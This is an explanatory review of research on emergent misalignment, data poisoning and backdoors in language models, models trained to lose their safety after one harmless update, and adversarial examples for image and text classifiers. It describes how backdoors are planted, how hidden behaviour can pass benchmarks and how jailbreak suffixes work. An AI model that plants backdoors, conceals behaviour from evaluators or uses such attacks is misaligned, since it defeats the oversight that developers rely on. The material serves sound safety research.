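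In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time at every share of insecure code up to 90%. Training on insecure code alone does cause broad misalignment, so misalignment on these questions seems to rise abruptly between 90% and 100%. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned at a share of 20% and 25.0% at 90%, so almost all of the rise came before 20%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 31.2% and 43.3%.

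So misalignment in the same models either rises steeply near 90% or rises early and soon levels off, depending on the prompt. Averages also hide some abrupt changes. With the coding prompt, misalignment on certain questions jumped once the share passed a particular level, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

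When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with good data, one study found no effect on moral alignment at any mixture, one found mild misalignment at 75% insecure code, and one found almost none at 90% unless the prompt resembled code. The studies used different questions, graders and good data. Wang and colleagues added secure code, whereas Dubiński and colleagues added chat. Chat data directly trains the model to behave well on ordinary questions, which may explain why it kept misalignment hidden at a higher percentage of insecure code.

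When the good and bad training data are more alike, misalignment can also be limited to one topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

### How little good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples (the paper gives 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and that 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a wider range of tests, some misbehavior was still above its original level after 180 steps.

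This reversal looks less complete with different prompts. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. A small amount of good data can therefore move a model back across the threshold for some prompts but not for others.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

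The effect of bad data depends on more than its dose. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthened that effect. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. It had learned a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

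The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. The first three rows below are for Qwen3-8B, and the last is for a small image classifier.

| Poisoned data | Behavior measured with the trigger present | Poison only | Poison plus clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to speak German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete 19th-century bird names | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
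| Cheating on small tasks, with a prompt that allows it | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, mislabeled as 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Extra training time doesn't explain the German result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matched clean examples with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with math problems gave 6.0%, no higher than the poisoned data alone.

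Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has two inputs, one for the task and one for the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data don't show which one causes the behavior. Training puts most of the weight on the task, because the task is the larger input and a smaller change in its coefficient is enough to fit the data. The backdoor then has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the behavior, shifts the weight to the trigger.

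The fraction of the behavior that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger is

T = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely their tasks match, and a and c represent the training's resistance to changing the two coefficients. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean data, T is 3% with no clean examples, 44% with 1,500 and 69% with 10,000. It then levels off toward 77%. The curve is steep at first but has no cliff.

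With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the measured rate of German answers was zero with no poison, 58.7% at 30% poison and zero again at 100%. A single threshold cannot describe a rate that rises and then falls. The regression also produces a peak, but at about 50% poison when the tasks are perfectly matched. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.2, which is low for data that differs mainly in the user's name. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because the location of the peak varied between repeated experiments.

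The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones, or 0.5% of the data. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the training set contained.

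Clarke's language experiments used two small models and data built for the purpose. The German effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the usual training algorithm, AdamW, with plain gradient descent. Even so, a developer could test a batch of data by training a model on it alone, approve the batch, and then create a backdoor by adding it to a larger dataset.

### Harmful behavior from harmless data

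In some cases, none of the training data is bad. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of advice that was appropriate in its own setting. One dataset contained advice to select animals by sex for breeding. Another contained advice to preserve research data so that other scientists could use it. They then asked the models similar questions about people, such as whether to treat employees differently by gender or what an app should do with its users' data.

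Misaligned answers about gender rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29–51% after, depending on the model. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%. Scores on general safety tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Adding up to 4,000 examples of general safety data did not reliably help, but adding 50 examples of good answers about privacy returned the rate of misaligned privacy answers to its original level.

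Before training, the paired questions about research data and app data produced similar activity inside the models, and fine-tuning shifted the activity for both in similar directions. Reducing this similarity during training lowered misalignment in most cases. It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice, because an AI model wrote the training examples and test questions as matching pairs, and another made the questions more challenging. Rewording the questions reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. The team also used an existing instruction dataset, Dolly, picking 391 examples in which the answer compares several options and chooses one. Training on these caused more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random examples.

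### One line of instruction

Adding one sentence to the training prompts can also change how a model generalizes from the same answers. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and left it out during testing, the model still often used capitals but answered in English.

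They call this inoculation prompting. Their explanation is that the added line already makes Spanish likely, so training does less to change the model's general tendency to speak it. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, although the models still learned to write the insecure code. The effect depended on the line's meaning. Neither a similar sentence that did not mention errors in the code nor a meaningless string of characters had such an effect.

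A separate study with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), added an instruction to write code that passes the supplied test but fails on anything else. It proposes testing candidate instructions on the original model and choosing the one that causes the most bad behavior.

Adding one sentence changes each example only slightly, but the sentence appears in thousands of them. This method may also move the problem rather than remove it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation line, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced this misbehavior but did not eliminate it. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was an inoculation line, and the clean data worsened the misbehavior under that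 line.

### Does the order of training matter?

Since training changes the weights, fine-tuning could in principle show hysteresis. Marco Pollanen tested for it in *The Viscosity of Logic* using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is preferred. The setting β controls the trade-off between fitting these preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen trained one group of Mistral-7B models for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and a second group for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 more at β = 0.01.

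Pollanen scored the models on three logic problems by how much more probable they made the right answer than a wrong one. The average over five random seeds was +0.29 for the direct path and −0.12 for the path through 0.02. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032. A Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume normally distributed differences, gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. Scores for following format instructions also fell (p = 0.021). Resistance to users' false claims fell too, but not significantly.

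The result suggests that the higher β lowered the scores, but the second group also had twice as much training. More steps at β = 0.01 might have lowered the scores just as much, and Pollanen reports no group that spent all 400 steps at that value, so the experiment does not show that the higher β was responsible.

Pollanen also reports a sharp transition when training started afresh at each of 13 values of β. In the main run with Mistral-7B, the logic score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but negative at the other ten values, including 0.009. The positive scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.13 at β = 0.006. At β = 0.01, the score was 0.04 in the main run but averaged 0.29 in the five-seed test, so the narrow band of good performance could largely be noise. Neither Llama 2 7B nor Qwen1.5 7B had a similar band.

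### Two models with the same answers

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can answer every possible question identically, yet one becomes harmful after a single harmless training step. They also build language models that behave nearly this way.

Their definitions start with a set O of forbidden input-output pairs (x, y). A model f is *statically O-aligned* if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. One step of gradient descent on a dataset V changes the model's weights from θ to θ − α∇L(θ; V), where α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on V. The model is *V-robust O-aligned* if it still avoids every forbidden pair after one such step, for any α ≥ 0.

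The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second, weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. Suppose both versions train for one step of size 0.1 on an input of 1 whose correct output is 0.9. Both start with an output of 1, an error of 0.1, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99, so the output falls to about 0.98. In the second, the large weight falls only from 10 to 9.999, but the small one falls from 0.1 to 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.

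The general construction uses matrices. Suppose the last two layers multiply their input x by W₁ and then W₂. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output is still W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x, so no test of inputs and outputs can detect the change. But the gradients depend on A, and so does the model after an update.

The theorem is that, for a forbidden pair (x₀, τ) and an update set V, some A leaves every current output unchanged but makes the output for x₀ exactly τ after one step on V. The proof uses a family of matrices that stretch one direction by an adjustable amount. As the stretch varies, the output for x₀ after the step changes continuously and without limit, upward or downward depending on the direction, so it equals τ for some choice of stretch and direction.

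The formal version assumes squared loss and updates only the last two linear layers, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The model must make some error on V, and its errors there must be related closely enough to x₀ for the update to affect the output at x₀. The researchers say the result extends to other loss functions. A second theorem covers several forbidden pairs at once. Controlling m pairs requires a hidden layer with more than m + 1 units, so larger networks can conceal more pairs.

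No black-box evaluation, however extensive, can therefore certify that a model will remain safe after an update. The theorem shows that models that fail this way can exist, but not how common they are. The designer also chooses A based on V and the step size, so the theorem does not provide one model that fails after every possible update. It also does not rule out detecting the problem by inspecting the weights or testing the model after an update.

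In their experiments, the team used ordinary training instead of the matrix A. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to minimize the sum of two losses. One rewarded safe answers from the current weights, and the other rewarded harmful answers from the weights the model would have after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests that were not in the training data.

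| Data for the single update | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly, another instruction dataset | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K, math problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

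Before the update, the fragile Llama looked almost as safe as the ordinary one, and the fragile Mistral looked safer than its ordinary counterpart. One step on Alpaca data reduced the fragile Llama's safety score from 0.954 to 0.085 but barely changed the ordinary model's. The same method concealed other failures. After the step, the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% as it began to give false answers, and a version trained to withhold certain facts about fictitious authors revealed all of them.

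In another test, the researchers had Llama memorize random sequences that would appear only after an update. The number of sequences it could memorize this way grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights they trained, as the second theorem suggests.

The fragility depended heavily on the kind of update. Math problems barely triggered it, and Dolly examples left the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia almost intact. Step size also mattered. The method worked with steps of 0.001 and 0.0001, but at 0.00001 the models either failed the safety tests before the update or did not change after it. Each fragile model was tested only at the step size it had trained for, and only before and after the step, so the results don't show whether safety collapses partway through or declines steadily.

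Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained this fragility into the models and do not claim it is common in ordinary ones. They leave open whether it can arise naturally, though they think milder versions might, such as safety that fails after many harmless updates. They acknowledge that, without the exact matrix construction, a broad enough set of questions might expose their fragile models. They reply that a developer who knows the benchmark can add its questions to the training data, so that the model passes while the hidden behavior remains.

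## Adversarial inputs and the shape of decision boundaries

Someone can make a classifier fail without changing its weights by finding a small change that moves an input across a decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues reported such changes to images more than a decade ago. Images remain the best-studied case because researchers can alter pixels by tiny amounts and measure the change exactly.

### Defining an adversarial example

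Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier labels wrongly, where the change δ is no larger than a stated limit ε. The distance from x to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the label.

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image in one of two ways. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file records them in steps of 1/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32×32 color image by one step gives an L∞ size of 1/255 and an L2 length of 0.22.

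Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and measure the share of images the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this measurement is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause the classifier to mislabel more images.

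### How small changes add up

A linear score multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, with some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by one step (1/255) and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount. All 150,528 changes push the score in the same direction, and the total shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is a log-odds, that is enough to move a probability from 5% to 95%.

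Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically shifts by only 0.015. The attacker's change shifts the score 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values, 150,528. A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller change that an attacker has chosen to match its weights.

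Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that they are close enough to linear around a typical image for this sum to explain adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a consequence of that idea. If the boundary near an image is flat, the error rate under random noise fixes the distance to it:

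d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away from the original image. In a 32×32 color image, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy image is about 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error is.

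Ford and colleagues measured the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. For most images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the error rate would imply if the boundary were flat. This estimate is less accurate for individual images. With noise added, one photograph of a panda was labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.246, but an attack aimed at a poodle label succeeded at 0.189. An attack free to produce any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

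### The concentration argument

The linear calculation applies to one classifier with known weights. A broader argument is meant to show that every classifier must have adversarial examples. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points are close to any set that contains a reasonable share of them.

If the data are spread over a high-dimensional space much like a bell curve in every direction, and the classifier has a nonzero probability of error, then most inputs it gets right must be close to one it gets wrong.

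The numbers are easiest to work out for a Gaussian distribution, in which each of n values varies independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error set is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary, and contains 1% of the points, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the center. Half of all points are on the boundary's side of the center, so they are within 2.33 of an error, even though a typical point is about √n from the center, or 388 when n is 150,528.

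| Error rate | Half of all points are within | 99% of all points are within | First distance as a share of 388 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 1.2% |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 1.5% |

Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. The distances also stay the same as n grows, while the typical point moves farther from the center, so the required change shrinks relative to the input.

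Sudakov and Tsirelson and, separately, Borell proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the 1970s. It states that of all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space has the fewest points within any given distance of it. An error set of any other shape with the same probability would therefore be close to at least as many inputs, and errors scattered in small pockets would be even closer to most inputs.

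### Adversarial Spheres

The link between error rate and distance comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first released as *Adversarial Spheres*. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a task that satisfies the first premise exactly. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

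A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a network with error rate μ can have an average distance to an error of at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n. For an error rate of one in ten million, this gives 0.23, so the network was not far from the limit. The same held for 60 other networks with three architectures and various amounts of training data.

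One of these architectures has an ellipsoidal decision boundary described by 500 numbers, and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 are between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, well over half of the numbers were outside that range. The error rate was still too small to measure because the mistakes in different directions usually canceled, but an attacker could choose a direction in which they did not.

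Gilmer and colleagues also started this network at a perfect solution and continued training. Its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training favors confidence on typical points, and the changes that increase this confidence can cause errors on extremely rare points.

### Are real images spread out enough?

Photographs are far from a Gaussian cloud, because neighboring pixels tend to be alike, while random pixel values look like static. Several groups have therefore used real images to estimate how robust a classifier could be if it still makes some errors. They look for where a small set of misclassified inputs could lie so that small changes would move as few images as possible into it.

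*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reported a large gap in most settings between the limit that concentration sets on robustness and the best robust networks of the time. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched over half-spaces and found better placements for the error region. On CIFAR-10, with their best placement, more than 93% of images could not be moved into the error region by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. One of the strongest networks in the later study by Salvatore and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 71% against changes of the same size. Concentration alone therefore cannot explain most of the remaining failures on this dataset.

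The 93% figure is an estimated limit and does not show that anyone knows how to build such a classifier. It assumes that errors occur where they reduce robustness least, but real classifiers tend to fail on confusing images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) accounted for which images have ambiguous labels, and its estimated limit was closer to what robust networks achieve.

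There is also a proof that robust classifiers exist for some kinds of data. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that if each class occupies a very small volume and the classes are well separated, assigning each class its own region plus a margin gives a robust classifier. They also proved a partial converse. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is squeezed into a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. (They call such data "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in concentration of measure.)

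In one example on a high-dimensional sphere, class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly, and a flat cut at 0.1 separates the two. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 across the cut, and almost no class 2 points are close enough to cross. If the classes are equally common, the attack therefore breaks about 5% of points. The general bound fails here because class 1 is packed densely around P.

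Real images seem to be squeezed in this sense. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) took each class of image and fitted the smallest box they could around it, aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical width of the box was 0.45 at 32×32 pixels and 0.05 at 96×96. With these estimates, a leading impossibility theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, so it guarantees nothing about such images.

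This is weaker evidence that robust classifiers are possible. The box around all the seed classes together also shrank, from a typical width of 0.65 to 0.10, which means that much of the effect comes from what photographs have in common rather than from tighter classes. The researchers did not measure how well separated the classes were, and they needed up to 100 altered copies of each photograph to have enough images for the calculation.

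### What higher resolution changes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier in one respect as image resolution increased, even though their data violate the theory's premise. They shrank the same photographs to four resolutions and trained 192 networks, covering three datasets, four architectures and four levels of defense. They measured the change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

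The table uses the most robust network at each resolution. The average change per value is the root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255, and the total L2 length follows from it.

| Task | Change per value at 64×64 | Change per value at 400×400 | Total length at 64×64 | Total length at 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 30 dishes | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Naming 15 vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
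| Naming the AI tool that made an image | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images are easier to attack in the sense that each pixel value needs to change less, which makes the attack harder to see. But the total length of the change goes up in all three tasks. In the Gaussian example, the total length would stay the same. If an attacker enlarged a 64×64 change to 400×400, the change per value would stay the same and the total length would grow by a factor of 6.25. The measured results fall between these two cases, so attackers gain from having more pixels to adjust, but less than the concentration argument implies.

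Part of the gain must come from the attacker's extra freedom rather than from a larger network input. One of the four architectures used a fixed image encoder, CLIP, which resizes every image to 224×224 before processing it. The mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version on seeds still fell tenfold as the original image size increased from 64×64 to 400×400.

Attackers could also choose which wrong label the networks gave, using a perturbation only 1.5 to 2 times as long as one that accepted any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks' design is the main cause of the trend with resolution.

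### Explanations based on the network

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) shows that a network can be fragile before it has seen any data. The proof applies the geometric argument to the network's random starting weights and fixes a single input, so it does not require spread-out data. If the network's first layer connects to every pixel value and it uses a certain kind of symmetric activation function, there is at least a 97% chance that a 150,528-value input can be changed by 3.1% of its length in a way that reverses the sign of the output.

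The theorem does not cover trained networks, and it guarantees little about the convolutional networks that usually process photographs. For convolutional networks, the relevant dimension is the number of values at each position in the image. A color photograph has only three, and the guarantee is useful only when there are many more.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a different geometric cause. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as all the images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample from this set by starting with random static and adjusting it until it meets that threshold. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. They argue that a set filling nearly every dimension must pass close to any image.

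Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets of images that they confidently assigned to a class, though even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions. This correlation is limited evidence that high dimensionality makes networks vulnerable. If random noise needs only a slight adjustment before a network classifies it as a cat, the adjusted samples will keep almost all of the noise's dimensions. A high measured dimension is then largely another sign that the decision boundary is close. The experiment clearly shows that networks are confident about images no person would recognize. CLIP's set for a meaningless string of letters was as high-dimensional as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

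### Measuring the boundary around real images

The theories predict different boundary shapes near a photograph. Adversarial examples could come from rare, isolated pockets, sharp spikes in a boundary that is otherwise far away, or a broad surface that passes close by. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's shape directly around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class.

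For each photograph, the researchers searched for the shortest change that altered the label. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. These directions define a 50-dimensional slice of the space of images, centered on the photograph. To find out whether the boundary also stayed close between those directions, the researchers picked 100 random directions within slices of increasing size and moved along each until the label changed.

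The search found 50 directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly as the slice grew. In a few cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the directions than along either one. These results suggest that the nearby boundary is a broad surface rather than a set of isolated pockets or spikes, which agrees with the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues found.

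The table shows the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 network still classified correctly after a change of a given length along the nearest of the 50 directions and along the tenth. One copy of the network was trained normally, and the other was trained adversarially, which means attacked images were added to its training data.

| Length of change | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
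|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

A change of length 0.25 is small, equivalent to moving every value in the image by about one step of 1/255. It was enough to alter the ordinary network's label for nearly all images along the nearest direction and for about nine in ten along the tenth.

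Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available. About 13% of the length of a change in a random direction lies within a given 50-dimensional slice, so noise can easily fail to cross a boundary that is close throughout the slice. A network can therefore look stable when tested with noise even though its nearest errors are not isolated.

The measurements also leave out some distant parts of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues counted a random direction only if the label changed before any pixel value left the range from 0 to 1. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of directions met this condition, so the average distances are probably too low. The slices were also smaller for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of images.

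The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 work with a much larger network, WideResNet-70. With ordinary training, the two networks had almost the same boundary distances. With adversarial training, the larger network had somewhat greater distances, but this gap was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training. They conclude that training method affects the boundary more than architecture or accuracy does. The conclusion rests on two related architectures and one training run for each CIFAR-10 network, so it may not extend to very different designs.

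### What adversarial training does and does not change

In adversarial training, an attack searches for a change to a training image, within a fixed limit, that makes the current network mislabel it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. It repeats both steps throughout training because each adjustment creates new weak points.

The main benefit is that the boundary moves roughly eight times farther away. In the table above, the length at which half of the initially correct images fail rises from just over 0.1 to about 0.8. (The abstract by Paiton and colleagues describes the distances as shrinking, but their results show them growing.) The boundary also becomes flatter, and the changes that cross it become easier to see and sometimes more meaningful. For example, the attack made the adversarially trained network mistake a ship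 for a car by adding shapes that looked like wheels.

Adversarial training also makes networks more resistant to random noise. Ford and colleagues found that much of the gain against attacks on noisy images came from the lower error rate on those images, as the link between error rate and distance to the decision boundary would predict. Training on noisy images also improved resistance to both noise and attacks, though it helped more with noise.

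But larger changes can still push an input across the boundary of an adversarially trained network. The network in the table was trained against changes of length 0.5, and its accuracy fell from 65% at that length to 36% at length 1 and 3% at length 2. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 91%, compared with 95% for the ordinary network. In the study of resolution, adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of 12 combinations of task and resolution, but the change per pixel value needed to flip the output still fell as images grew.

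Robustness to adversarial inputs does not make a network classify images as people do. Salvatore and colleagues generated images that networks confidently assigned to a class. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the images were all static. For a network with 71%, the horse, dog and deer were recognizable, but most of the other classes still looked like noise.

Many defenses have looked successful until someone designed an attack for them, and a high robust accuracy can always drop under a new attack. Randomized smoothing avoids this risk by guaranteeing a minimum distance from an input to the decision boundary, but only for a specified type of change.

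### What carries over to text

Text has no equivalent of moving a pixel value by 1/255, because the smallest change to a prompt is to insert, delete or replace one token. A program can slightly change the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model, but the result generally matches no token that a user could type. Tests on text therefore need a different definition of distance from the one used for images.

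Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but ignores meaning, so adding "not" to a sentence counts as a smaller change than faithfully paraphrasing it. A distance based on meaning would do the reverse, but it requires judging which texts mean the same thing, and a model that makes this judgment has its own decision boundaries.

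This problem also affects what counts as an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe three definitions in the literature, under which an altered input is adversarial if the classifier's answer (1) changes, (2) is wrong for the altered input, or (3) differs from the right answer for the original input. The three nearly coincide for faint changes to a photograph, because the right answer stays the same. They can disagree for text, where a small change can alter the right answer. A justified flip, in which the right answer and the model's answer change together, is adversarial under the first and third definitions but not the second.

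The way small influences add up partly carries over to text. If each of 20 tokens adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a behavior, together they add 6, about as much as the 150,528 pixel changes in the linear example. This sum is only a rough guide because tokens affect one another. An attacker also has many options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about ten million ways to replace one token in a 100-token prompt and about 50 trillion ways to replace two, though most would damage the meaning.

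Automated searches have found suffixes, often nonsensical-looking, that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Adding a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request is a large change by edit distance, but a person would say the request is still the same. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a vast number of nonsense sequences probably lead to any given next token, though they did not measure this for text as they did for images. They cite a 2024 study by Yamamura and Ganguli that used such sequences to get better grades from a language model grader.

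The concentration argument also applies to text, but it is weaker there. Suppose every token is drawn independently and 1% of 1,000-token texts cause an error. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that at least half of all such texts can be turned into one that causes an error by replacing at most 67 tokens, or about 7% of their length. For 100-token texts with the same error rate, the bound is 21 replacements, or 21% of the length, which is not a small change. The tokens in real text are also far from independent, and the nearby error that the inequality guarantees may be gibberish that no user would write.

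## How rare these regions are in ordinary use

We can't tell how often anyone crosses a boundary just from knowing that it is close. People who call knife-edge regions "rare" may mean that few inputs lie exactly on the boundary, that few lie near it, that few users reach it, or that few searches find it. Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false.

### Four meanings of "rare"

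Almost no inputs lie exactly on a decision boundary, but many can be close to one, as Paiton and colleagues found with photographs and an ordinary image classifier.

Even when few inputs are near a boundary, a system that handles many inputs may reach it often. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) gives an example from computer design. At every instruction, a computer checks whether another device has sent it a request. If the request arrives at exactly the wrong instant, the circuit can settle on a voltage halfway between those for 0 and 1, which some parts of the machine may read as 0 and others as 1. Lamport thinks that some systems probably failed once or twice a week for this reason before engineers recognized the problem. At a million checks per second, one failure a week is one in about 600 billion checks.

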